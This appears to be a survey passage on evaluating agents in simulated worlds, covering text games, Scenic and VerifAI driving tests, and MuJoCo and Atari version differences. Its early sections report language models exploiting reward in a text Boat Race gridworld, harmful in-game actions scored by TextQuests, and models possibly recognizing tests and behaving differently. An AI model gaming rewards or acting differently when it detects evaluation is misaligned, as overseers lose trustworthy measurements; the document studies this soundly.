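Generated games address the problem more directly, because a newly generated game has no published walkthrough. *BALROG* (2024) uses three kinds of TextWorld game and varies the number of rooms, obstacles and distracting side rooms. *Memorilla* (2026), which introduces a method for compressing a language model's past text into memory vectors, uses six levels of difficulty, with 15 to 65 rooms and quests of 6 to 74 steps. The four longer levels supply only 40 of the 800 training prompts but half of the 40 test games, so the test shows whether what the model learned in shorter games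 carries over to longer ones. The paper gives a limit of 50 turns per run. If this limit also applied to the longest quests, an agent that typed one command per turn could not have finished them.

New games generated by TextWorld still follow the same conventions. For example, the adjective on a key always matches what it opens, so a red key opens a red chest. An agent can choose the right key in every generated game by matching words, without learning anything about locks. Making the red key open the blue chest would reveal an agent that only matches words. TextWorld has also been public since 2018, so models may have seen its rules and typical phrases in training even if they haven't seen a particular game.

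Researchers could test for memorized solutions by altering a famous game, which would preserve the game's quality. They would move an object that the published solution depends on and, in a second version, an object that it doesn't. A model that relies on a memorized solution should do much worse in the first version and about as well as usual in the second. But hand-written descriptions can contradict the altered world. For example, Zork's opening text mentions a white house with a boarded front door. If that text stays the same when the experimenter opens the door in the object tree, the experimenter will have caused any resulting confusion. TextWorld avoids this problem by generating descriptions from the current facts.

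### Does the model know that it is a game?

A language model may detect that a world is artificial and act differently as a result. In TALES, the prompt begins with a statement that the model is playing a text-based game, so the model doesn't have to work this out. The statement is harmless in a test of whether a model can find a key, but it matters in a test of how the model behaves when it could do harm.

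TextQuests reports a harm score, the sum of a model's harmful actions in a game weighted by severity. GPT-5 scored 17.2 without hints and 21.8 with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 15.9 to 25.6, while o3's fell slightly, from 18.7 to 17.2. Some games may require theft or violence to progress, so a model that gets further has more opportunities for both, and a player who robs a fictional house is playing the game as designed. A researcher could use the checkpoints to compare models only on the parts of a game that all of them reached, but the score would still measure only their behaviour in a game.

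*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent can earn reward in ways the designer didn't intend. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to sail around a course but can collect reward by going back and forth over the same spot. A model that recognizes these puzzles might play safely because it remembers the intended answer. To make recognition less likely, the prompts show only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, and don't mention the goal, the reward structure or safety. Each model played 100 episodes with five random seeds, and GPT-5-Mini was among those that exploited the reward in Boat Race.

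The unexplained grid hides the puzzle's purpose, but it is unrealistic, and a model could still recognize the puzzle from its layout. Leaving out the goal also makes the result harder to interpret. If the model isn't told to complete laps, going back and forth for reward doesn't show that it ignored that goal. The model's reasoning can show that it recognized a test but can't rule this out, since it may have done so without writing it down.

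Household tasks allow a more natural presentation. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses an ALFWorld prompt that tells the model it is a home robot, but the text still lists items as "armchair 1" and "coffeetable 1", labels that would be out of place in a real home. Because the facts and the wording are separate, a researcher could run identical tasks under both prompts, with and without the numbered names, and then ask the model whether it thought the home was real. If its answers changed with the wording but its actions didn't, the artificial style would matter little for those tasks. The style might matter a great deal for actions such as taking someone else's belongings, so the comparison would have to include them.

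## Scenic: describing families of driving scenes as probabilistic programs

Moving a key in a text game changes one fact in one world, but people who test automated cars usually need hundreds of worlds. Suppose a tester suspects that a car's camera software has trouble with badly parked cars. The tester wants many scenes that contain one and differ in everything else, such as the street, the time of day and the model of the parked car. If every scene shows the same street, the street may be the cause of a failure. Placing objects entirely at random doesn't work either, because some cars would face sideways and others would overlap.

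Scenic is a programming language for describing families of scenes. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) introduced it for still scenes, and Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added behaviour over time. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene, with a position, an angle and other properties for every object. A separate simulator, such as the driving simulator CARLA or the video game Grand Theft Auto V, renders the images and computes the physics.

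### A badly parked car in ten lines

The lines of this program from `ego` to `roadDirection` are an example by Fremont and colleagues. The other lines show more features of the language.

```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *
param weather = 'RAIN'
param time = Range(8, 20) * 60
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = Car left of spot by 0.5,
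    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
require (distance to parked) < 15
require[0.5] parked can see ego
```

The first line loads the game's roads, kerbs and car models. The next two fix the weather and draw a time between 8 am and 8 pm, in minutes after midnight. `ego` is the car that carries the camera. The program gives it no position, so it gets the default, a random point on a road, and faces the way the traffic flows. `spot` is a random point on the part of the kerb that the camera can see, and `badAngle` is an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to either side. The parked car stands half a metre from the kerb, turned by that angle from the direction of the road. The half metre runs from the kerb to the side of the car, so Scenic has to pick the model and look up its width before it can place the car. It works out this order by itself. (Version 3 of the language needs the word `new` before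 each `Car`.)

The last two lines are requirements. The first is hard, so the parked car must be less than 15 metres away in every scene. The second is soft, and requires the parked car to face the camera car in at least half of the scenes. Scenic adds three more hard requirements, which the tester can switch off for particular objects: every object must lie inside the mapped area, no objects may overlap, and every object must be visible from the camera car.

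Scenic enforces a soft requirement by treating it as a hard one with the stated probability and ignoring it otherwise. Fremont and colleagues write that the condition will then hold at least that often, but this depends on when the program makes the random choice. Suppose a program requires with probability 0.5 that a parked car face the camera, and the car would do so in 10 percent of scenes without the requirement. If the program chooses once for each finished scene and then draws until a scene fits, the share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent. If it chooses again at every attempt, as the paper's formal definition implies, the share is only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 18 percent. A tester who needs a certain share should measure it in the finished set.

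### How many attempts a scene takes

Scenic enforces hard requirements by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene, checks the requirements, throws the scene away if any of them fails, and starts again. Let p be the probability that a draw passes. The program always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it started, so the expected number of attempts N satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

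If 2 percent of randomly drawn scenes meet a program's requirements, Scenic needs 50 attempts on average to produce a valid scene, and one scene in a hundred takes more than 228. The pass rates of independent requirements multiply, so three requirements that are each met a fifth of the time take 125 attempts on average. If no scene can meet a requirement, the program runs forever. Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable programs they tried needed several hundred attempts at most, which took a few seconds. Before drawing, Scenic also removes some positions that can't produce a valid scene, such as points too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit. This can cut the number of attempts to a third or less, and it doesn't change the distribution of scenes because it never removes a valid one.

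Rejection can change the distribution of variables that no requirement mentions. Suppose a program picks a car or a bus with equal probability, and the car fits in 80 percent of draws but the bus in only 40 percent. Two thirds of the finished scenes will show a car. This does not matter if the tester compares failure rates for the two vehicles, but an overall failure rate will give cars twice the weight of buses, although the program appears to treat them equally.

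### Behaviours and monitors

A behaviour is a function attached to an object that acts over time. At each time step it chooses actions, such as a throttle setting. Scenic sends them to the simulator, which moves the world forward by one step, and then reads back the new positions and speeds. This one, adapted from an example in the 2020 paper, makes the parked car pull out as the tested car approaches:

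```
behavior PullOut(threshold=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The tester can replace the 15 metres with `Range(10, 20)` to vary the danger. Behaviours can also contain interrupts, for example to brake whenever something comes within 5 metres and then return to following the lane. Unlike a Toybox user, a Scenic programmer can't overwrite an object's position halfway through a run and can only move it through actions, so the cars obey the simulator's physics throughout.

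A monitor is a function that runs alongside the simulation and belongs to no object. It might record whether cars A and B have entered an intersection, and discard the simulation if car C enters before them. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues added temporal logic operators such as "always" and "until" to the language in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023), so a single requirement can now replace an eight-line monitor of this kind. Monitors remain available for more complicated conditions, but a program must now start each one explicitly, according to Scenic's *Statements Reference*.

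Discarding a simulation wastes far more time than discarding a scene. When a simulation was discarded, Scenic's simulator interface used to try again from the same starting scene, running up to 100 simulations that might well all fail in the same way. Version 3 draws a new scene by default.

Requirements on a running simulation can also hide failures. In an invented example, a tester writes `require eventually ego in intersection` to make sure something interesting happens. Out of 1,000 runs, the tested car freezes before the intersection in 50 and hits another car in 20. Scenic discards the 50, so the report shows 20 collisions in 950 runs and no freezing. It is safer to place requirements only on the car's surroundings and to log the runs that Scenic discards.

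### How VerifAI looks for failures

VerifAI, a toolkit by the same Berkeley group, runs simulations to search for failures (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). The tester chooses the variables to sample, either as a list of ranges or as a Scenic program, and writes a safety rule in a formal notation that specifies what must be true and when. For each run, a monitor computes a number, ρ, that is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it. If the rule is that the car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, ρ is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5. A run in which the closest distance is 2.23 metres has a ρ of −0.27.

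A passive sampler draws each case without regard to earlier results, while an active sampler uses the earlier values of ρ to choose the next cases. Suppose the pedestrian starts walking after a delay of 7 to 15 seconds, which the sampler divides into four equal intervals. If 14 of the 20 runs with the lowest ρ in the first 200 had delays of 9 to 11 seconds, the sampler takes 70 percent of the next batch's delays from that interval. This is the idea behind the cross-entropy method, one of VerifAI's active samplers. Another, Bayesian optimization, builds a model of how ρ depends on the variables and uses it to choose the next case. VerifAI stores the failures in an error table, with one column per variable, which the tester can search for patterns.

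Dreossi and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. VerifAI varied the positions and angles of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. It found that when the broken-down vehicle was orange, the car's neural network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the car changed lane too late and crashed.

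### Counting failures and finding them

Testers can estimate a failure rate from random sampling, but not reliably from active search. If 38 of 1,000 cases drawn at random from a distribution fail, the failure rate under that distribution is about 3.8 percent, give or take 1.2 points at 95 percent confidence. If an active sampler finds 38 failures in 1,000 runs, that count depends on how quickly the sampler homed in on them, so it is a poor guide to how common failures are.

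Dreossi and colleagues report 38 failures in 1,000 runs of a small network that balances a pole on a cart. The text describes sampling guided by the network's reward, but the figure caption describes the cases as randomly sampled. The 3.8 percent is a failure rate only if the caption is correct.

A tester can recover a failure rate from a search by recording how likely the sampler was to choose each case. In the pedestrian example, the interval from 9 to 11 seconds has a quarter of the original probability but gets 70 percent of the runs, so each of its runs should count 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. This works only if every interval keeps some chance of selection. A sampler that stops sampling an interval after one batch will miss any failures there.

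Random sampling needs many runs to rule out rare failures. If 1,000 random runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million runs.

Fremont and colleagues tested a simple driving program in CARLA. The tested car turns right at an intersection as its light turns green, and a crossing car runs the red light. The crossing car's speed, the distance at which the light changes, and the intersection vary randomly. The driving program had to stay more than 5 metres from the other car. It failed in about 21 percent of 2,000 runs on one map and 17 percent on another, a gap of about three standard errors. It failed most often at intersections with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where both cars merged into the same lane at the same time. The paper also reports that most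 failures came when the light changed at 15 to 25 metres, but the test varied this distance only from 10 to 20 metres, so one of these ranges must be wrong.

### Training a car detector on rendered scenes

The main study in the Scenic papers tested SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars, on pictures from Grand Theft Auto V. The game offers no usable map, so the researchers derived one from a bird's-eye image, and they had to manually remove some scenes with cars on pavements. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars in the pictures that it finds.

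The network was first trained on 4,000 general scenes with one to four cars. Its precision, the share of its boxes that were correct, was 85.7 percent on scenes at noon in sunshine and 72.8 percent on scenes at midnight in rain, while recall hardly changed.

Next they took 5,000 images from an existing collection, captured as the game's own drivers wandered around, and replaced 250 of them with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another.

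| Training images | Precision, ordinary test | Recall, ordinary test | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing collection only | 72.9 | 37.1 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| 5 percent replaced | 73.1 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 |

These are averages of eight training runs. If the paper's spreads are standard deviations, the gain of 6.1 points is about 2.5 standard errors, and a second measure of accuracy supports it more strongly. But the same program produced both the overlapping test images and the new training images. The result shows that the network learned this kind of overlap without losing accuracy elsewhere, but not how well it would do on photographs of real streets.

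A third experiment began with one failure, a picture of a single car that the network reported as three. Fremont and colleagues wrote variations of the scene, each keeping most of it fixed, and drew 150 images from each. Precision rose from 33 percent on the original to 80 percent when the model and colour of the car varied, but only to 51 percent when the background did. Because they had picked the original for its failure, almost any change was likely to help, so the comparison between variations is more informative than the rise. Further variations suggested that the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera contributed to the failure. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training set with images of close cars, and precision on the general test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 percent. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed picture instead lowered it to 78.7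 percent.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same cycle to an aircraft system from Boeing. Using VerifAI, the researchers found conditions in which the simulated plane strayed far from the centre line or left the runway. They sorted the failures by cause and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures.

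### Replaying simulated failures on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures found in simulation also occur on a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Apollo 3.5. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and wrote a Scenic program in which the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The program drew three values at random: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). The rule was the same as in the example above, with the 2.5 metres measured from centre to centre.

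Two percent of the 1,294 simulated cases broke the rule. The researchers picked seven cases to replay with a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. Two had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but had settings close to those of failed cases (M), and two had settings close only to those of safe cases (S).

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance on the track (m) |
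|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 |

Both failures reappeared on the track, in five of eight runs, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 were safe. If the six unsafe runs had been spread at random among the 23, five or more would have landed in the two F cases less than 1 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the simulator identified dangerous cases, though only for one intersection and one kind of pedestrian. Simulated distance alone would have been a poor guide to danger, because in M3 the simulated car stayed as far from the pedestrian as in the safest cases, but the real car had a near miss. M3 was recognizable as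 risky because similar settings had failed.

The saving in labour was large, because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs.

The same case could turn out very differently from run to run, partly because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To measure the remaining gap between simulation and reality, Fremont and colleagues took the actual settings from four track runs and simulated each five times. On a measure that combines metres and seconds, the simulated and real paths of the car differed by roughly 5 to 11 at the worst moment, while repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulator itself was deterministic, so the differences between repeats must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one. Fremont and colleagues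 conclude that the simulation isn't accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

They also looked for the causes of the unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same case, it detected the pedestrian but switched back and forth between yielding and overtaking. That planning failure also explains three of the other four unsafe runs. In the remaining run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. So a replay can reproduce the unsafe outcome without reproducing its cause, and an engineer who fixes only the fault found in simulation may leave another in place.

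### Programs written by language models

Scenic takes time to learn, and several groups now have language models write the programs. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) describes a system that prompts o4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder with a few example scripts to write new ones for CARLA. It builds on ChatScene, which keeps a database of Scenic snippets for common driving-scene elements. ChatScene mainly produces near misses, and the newer system modifies these scenarios until the cars collide. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models of different sizes at writing Scenic code for CARLA, and *Chat2Scenic* (2026) combines a snippet database with repeated rounds of generation.

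*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, uses language models to turn one-paragraph descriptions of collision reports into programs. Most of the programs closely follow Scenic's structure and syntax, but minor errors remain, particularly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. These errors may still matter, because a program that puts a van behind a pedestrian instead of in front still runs and produces hundreds of valid scenes of the wrong situation. Scenic provides the coordinates of every object, so a tester can catch many of these mistakes by drawing 50 scenes and checking automatically that the van blocks the view.

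In some scenes designed to end in a collision, no driver could have avoided the collision. Running a cautious reference driver through the same scenes would show which collisions a better system could have prevented.

### Scenario standards in industry

The car industry has its own formats, including OpenSCENARIO, from the standards body ASAM, which began as a file format for the moving parts of a simulated driving scene. OpenSCENARIO DSL is a language for describing scenarios more abstractly. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) combines OpenSCENARIO DSL with logic programming and automatic monitoring of the runs. It traces scenario-based testing to the German project PEGASUS and lists four levels of description: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. For the parked car, the functional scenario would be a sentence such as "the car passes a badly parked vehicle".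 The abstract scenario would state this as formal relations between objects, the logical one would give a range for each variable, such as 10 to 20 degrees, and the concrete one would fix each value, such as 14.2 degrees.

A Scenic program contains roughly what a logical scenario does, plus a probability distribution over the values. Fremont and colleagues say this distinguishes Scenic from the Measurable Scenario Description Language, an industry language from Foretellix in which distributions are optional. Without a distribution, a tester can still search the ranges for failures but can't calculate a failure rate.

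Scenic also has a general library for driving, with lanes, pedestrians and common behaviours, and reads road maps in standard formats. The same program can therefore run in any simulator that supports the library. Fremont and colleagues show one running in both CARLA and LGSVL. The scenes will have the same layout, but the rendering and physics will differ, so a car may pass a test in one simulator and fail it in the other.

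### Real sensors and real traffic

In VerifAI's orange car example, the network may confuse orange cones with any orange background, or it may have failed because of how one simulator draws orange paint. Simulated laser scanners also return fewer points than real ones, according to the track study. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) describes a way to check such failures without a track, using a Scenic program to search for real recordings that match the scene. If the detector also fails on those, the renderer is probably not the cause. The method covers only still scenes, and it can't check situations that nobody has recorded.

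Older versions of Scenic ignored objects that block the view, so they could label a car behind a building as visible, and researchers had to remove such pictures from training sets by hand. Version 3 traces lines of sight to account for these objects.

The distribution is a separate assumption, and a more accurate simulator doesn't improve it. Fremont and colleagues based the colours of their cars on real statistics, but the ranges in the pedestrian study were uniform, so the 2 percent of unsafe cases is a share of that range of settings. If real pedestrians produced the dangerous combinations a tenth as often as the program did, the rate for this situation would be 0.2 percent with the same car and simulator. Variables such as speed and weather are also independent unless the programmer links them, whereas real drivers tend to slow down in the rain.

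A failure rate also depends on the event that the program assumes. In the CARLA test, another car runs a red light in every simulation. If that happened in one of every 10,000 real right turns, a failure rate of 21 percent would mean about one violation in 48,000 turns, not counting violations caused by dangers that the program doesn't describe.

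## How rewrites and version changes alter results

The same Scenic program can give different results in CARLA and LGSVL, which are different simulators. Two environments with the same name can differ just as much. For example, two popular collections of tasks, OpenAI's Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, each include a version of Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Both versions run on the MuJoCo physics engine.

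| | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Four parts, three joints | One more torso part and one more joint |
| Reward per step | A bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a penalty for large torques | Between 0 and 1, and 0 after a fall |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues to step 1,000 |

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained three algorithms on both versions with 30 random seeds. SAC solved the Gym version but struggled with the Control Suite version. MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the environment, matched or beat SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the Control Suite. The choice of version therefore changed the algorithms' ranking as well as their scores. When the researchers stopped Gym from ending episodes after a fall, SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so that rule alone doesn't explain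 the gap. They didn't vary the body and the reward separately, so the cause remains unclear.

A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, trains without a task reward and learns a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In its original experiments, it learned varied, dynamic movements in the Gym version. In the Control Suite, where a fall doesn't end the episode, it learned to drop into different motionless poses.

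Changing one setting can alter a task without altering the score. In Ant, another MuJoCo task, a four-legged robot has to walk forward. The engine moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the agent chooses an action every five steps. For each action, the agent earns 1 point for staying healthy, plus its speed in metres per second. An ant that walks at 2 metres per second earns 3,000 points in 1,000 actions, before penalties, and covers 100 metres. If a researcher doubles the time between actions, the same walk still earns 3,000 points, but the ant covers 200 metres and can react only half as often.

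Changing the physics engine can also change results. *RFW-W* (2026), a project that builds objects for simulated robots, tested 2,257 objects by dropping them in four engines, with the same physical properties and collision shapes in each. It reports that only 81 percent of the objects received the same pass or fail label in all four. The labels from MuJoCo and Genesis matched for 94 percent of objects, and those from PyBullet and Isaac Sim for 88 percent.

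### Ant from version 0 to version 5

The Gym tasks, now part of Gymnasium, carry version numbers so that researchers can tell such changes apart. The Farama Foundation documents the changes in *Ant*, the task's reference page, and in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announces the latest version.

| Version | Simulator | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| v0, v1 | Early MuJoCo interface | v1 corrects configuration errors and allows 1,000 steps per episode |
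| v2 | mujoco-py 1.5 or later | New interface to the engine |
| v3 | mujoco-py | Users can alter reward weights and the robot model |
| v4 | MuJoCo's own Python module | The agent no longer observes contact forces by default, and the penalty for them is gone |
| v5 | The same module, 2.3.3 or later | Contact forces and their penalty return, with several corrections |

In v2 and v3, Ant's observation had 111 numbers, of which 27 gave the robot's position and speed and 84 gave the contact forces, six for each of 14 bodies. pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 were always zero, although the ant was standing on the ground. Another user explained on GitHub that MuJoCo stopped calculating these forces by default in version 2.0. Two researchers using different versions of MuJoCo could therefore both train on "Ant-v2" while only one of their agents received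 the contact forces. The observation still had 111 numbers, so the program ran without an error.

The users then debated how this affected published results. One argued that a comparison between two algorithms remains valid if both ran on the same version of MuJoCo. Another worried that an algorithm might win under MuJoCo 2.0 and lose under 1.5. The Hopper results make this worry reasonable, though neither user offered a measurement for Ant.

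The developers turned contact forces off by default in v4 of the MuJoCo Ant environment after an experiment in which agents seemed to learn better without them. A bug report reproduced in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* pointed out that the two groups of agents had trained on different reward functions, because only one group was penalized for contact. A maintainer conceded that the original reason for the change was wrong.

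In v5, the program computes this penalty by limiting each of 78 force values to between −1 and 1, adding their squares and multiplying the sum by 0.0005. The penalty is therefore at most 0.039 points per step, or 39 points per episode. That is less than 1 percent of the 6,000-point reward threshold that EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* lists for the task. If v4 limited the forces in the same way, the penalty can't have lowered the score by much directly, though it may still have changed what the agents learned.

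Ant's v5 observation has 105 numbers, because the developers left out six that belonged to the fixed world and were always zero. Leaving out such values made training 5 to 7 percent faster on Ant and the two humanoid tasks. But in EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, the Ant-v5 observation has only 27 numbers. This mismatch is at least easy to notice, since a network built for 105 inputs can't run on 27.

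Version 5 also corrected errors in other tasks. One robot had a friction of 0.9 under its right foot and 1.9 under its left. In another task, the contact penalty was always zero. Earlier versions of Ant gave the health bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. Because the episode ends by default at the first unhealthy step, this added only one extra point per fall, but the developers report faster learning since they removed it.

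Two changes matter especially to people who read or edit hidden state. Before v5, the diagnostic information gave the ant's position one physics step late. Version 4 removed v3's options for modifying the environment, so researchers who wanted them had to use v3 or v5 and therefore got a different baseline too.

The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, an overview of these tasks, compares their versions qualitatively. With default settings, training is identical on v2 and v3. Scores from v4 are comparable with those from v2 and v3, except on Ant and the humanoid tasks. Between v4 and v5, Half Cheetah behaves identically, Pusher behaves almost identically, and the other tasks differ, except Swimmer, which the page lists as both identical and nearly identical.

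A task's version number doesn't fully determine how the task behaves, because the physics engine has versions of its own. A GitHub user ran one task with several releases of MuJoCo and reported that collisions stopped working from release 3.0.0. MuJoCo's developers blamed the task's model file rather than the engine.

### Atari: repeated actions, skipped frames and lost lives

Results on ALE depend on how the experimenter runs the game as well as on the game itself. To show how much, Machado and colleagues used the Brute, an algorithm written to exploit the fact that the original ALE was deterministic. The Brute ignores the screen. It stores in a tree every action sequence it has tried and the reward that followed, and mostly repeats the best sequence so far. The researchers compared it with DQN and with Sarsa, a simpler learner that uses hand-designed features, before and after introducing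 sticky actions.

| Game | Setting | Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Deterministic | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Asterix | Sticky actions | 308 | 3,411 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | Deterministic | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Space Invaders | Sticky actions | 148 | 583 | 687 |

The Brute went from first to last in both games. In the other three games tested, it was already last. Sarsa and DQN, which unlike the Brute respond to the screen, lost little, but they swapped places in Space Invaders. Sarsa's lead there was smaller than the spread between its runs, so the swap may be due to chance.

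Frame skip, the number of frames for which each action lasts, changes what sticky actions do. At a repeat probability of 0.25 and one frame per action, a new action fails to take effect a quarter of the time. At four frames per action, the program draws again at each frame until the new action takes effect, so the action is lost entirely only if the old one persists for all four frames. The probability of that is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 percent. Frame skip also affects how much training a given number of frames provides, since 200 million frames at four frames per action contain 50 million decisions.

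The names under which Gymnasium offers the games have hidden these settings. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists the variants, here for the game Adventure:

| Name | Frames per action | Repeat probability |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure-v0 | 2 to 4, at random | 0.25 |
| Adventure-v4 | 2 to 4, at random | 0 |
| AdventureDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0 |
| AdventureNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 |
| ALE/Adventure-v5 | 4 | 0.25 |

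ALE 0.11 cut the number of registered names from 960 to 210 and kept only the last two kinds, which differ in both settings. The Atari environment in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* skips four frames, like v5, but sets the repeat probability to 0, so an agent that memorizes a sequence of actions can succeed there.

Researchers also disagree about what ends an episode. In many games the player has several lives. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), DQN and two of its successors ended a training episode at the first lost life but played whole games in the tests. A later practice lets the game continue but marks the lost life as an ending in the agent's training data. DQN normally learns from the target

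reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state),

and at an ending it drops the second term. A lost life then looks to the agent like the loss of all future reward, which is a strong lesson in staying alive that the game itself doesn't give. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compares runs with and without this information and concludes that their scores are not comparable. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the number of lives is information specific to each game.

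### Replaying the same actions in both versions

When someone rewrites an environment to make it faster, some changes may be deliberate. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), for example, altered some of the Control Suite's model files to improve performance. Other changes are mistakes, which researchers can look for in several ways.

In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a language model rewrite or build five environments, including a Pokémon battle simulator. They tested each at four levels: single components, combinations of components, whole episodes with the same random seeds and actions in both versions, and trained policies. In the whole-episode test, they compared every observation, reward and ending over 100 episodes and required an exact match, except in the physics task HalfCheetah, where each value could differ by up to 0.001.

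Replay can find the first step where two versions differ, but it covers only what happens in the replayed episodes. If a faulty rule applies in one episode out of 200, a replay of 100 episodes will miss it about 61 percent of the time. In a physics simulation, a mismatch is also hard to interpret because tiny rounding differences grow during a long replay. An experimenter who can set the hidden state can keep these differences from building up by copying the state of one simulator into the other before every step and comparing only the next state.

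The cause of a failed replay isn't always clear. When Karten and colleagues gave the language model only whole-episode tests for HalfCheetah, it made 42 attempts without producing a correct version. One of the faults was a wrong sign in the Coriolis force, which arises in rotating parts. With the component tests, the model needed five attempts. In the Pokémon simulator, component tests caught 68 percent of the bugs, while whole-episode replays caught 8 percent.

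### Comparing learning curves and rankings

A second approach is to train the same algorithm in both versions and compare the scores, as the JAXtari paper does. This tests the whole rewrite at once, but two quite different tasks can be equally hard to learn. If a rewrite made gravity a little stronger, an agent trained in it could adapt and reach the same score.

Researchers who compare an original environment with its rewrite must also use the same implementation of the learning algorithm in both. Otherwise they could easily blame the environment for a difference between implementations. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five published implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three of them played better than a human tester in half of their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15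 percent. The researchers traced the differences mainly to details of the code. In an earlier comparison of DQN implementations, for example, they found that Stable Baselines3 fills missing frames at the start of an episode with copies, while Dopamine fills them with zeros. They also repeated an older study with a different implementation of its algorithm, DDPG, and two of the three outcomes they tested flipped.

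Chance can also affect results. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks, advises against relying on the usual confidence intervals with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. JAXtari's comparison used three, so similar curves can rule out only large differences.

A third approach compares rankings, since researchers mostly use these environments to find out which algorithm is better. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the mean maximum rank violation, which robot researchers use to compare a simulator with real robots. It also works for two simulators. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 60 and 30 percent of the time in the original, and the rewrite reverses the order of the first two. Those two each get a violation of 0.2, the difference between their success rates in the original, and the third gets 0, so the average is 0.13. A swap between policies of nearly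 equal quality would add almost nothing to the average. The result applies only to the policies and conditions tested.

A ranking doesn't show how large the scores are, and a few algorithms, such as the three in Toybox's check, can fall into the same order by luck. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares a suite of 57 robot-control datasets with subsets of it. The best algorithm on a subset differed from the best on the full suite about 25 percent of the time for subsets of 10 and about 15 percent for subsets of 20. So a rewrite that includes only some of the original's tasks can change which algorithm wins, even if it copies those tasks perfectly.

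### Moving a trained policy across

The remaining approach is to train a policy in one version and run it in the other without further training. *UniLab* (2026), which presents a system for training robots, does this in both directions between two physics engines, running each policy for 100 episodes on each engine. Policies for walking, dancing and a wall flip always succeeded on both engines, while those for a shuttle run did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar one. But a policy that always succeeds may still stumble more often in one engine, and the success rate doesn't measure this if the policy recovers in time.

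Karten and colleagues measured scores instead, and report that all five environments passed an equivalence test. This test requires the data to rule out a difference larger than a margin the researchers choose in advance. An ordinary test can fail to find a difference just because there were too few runs.

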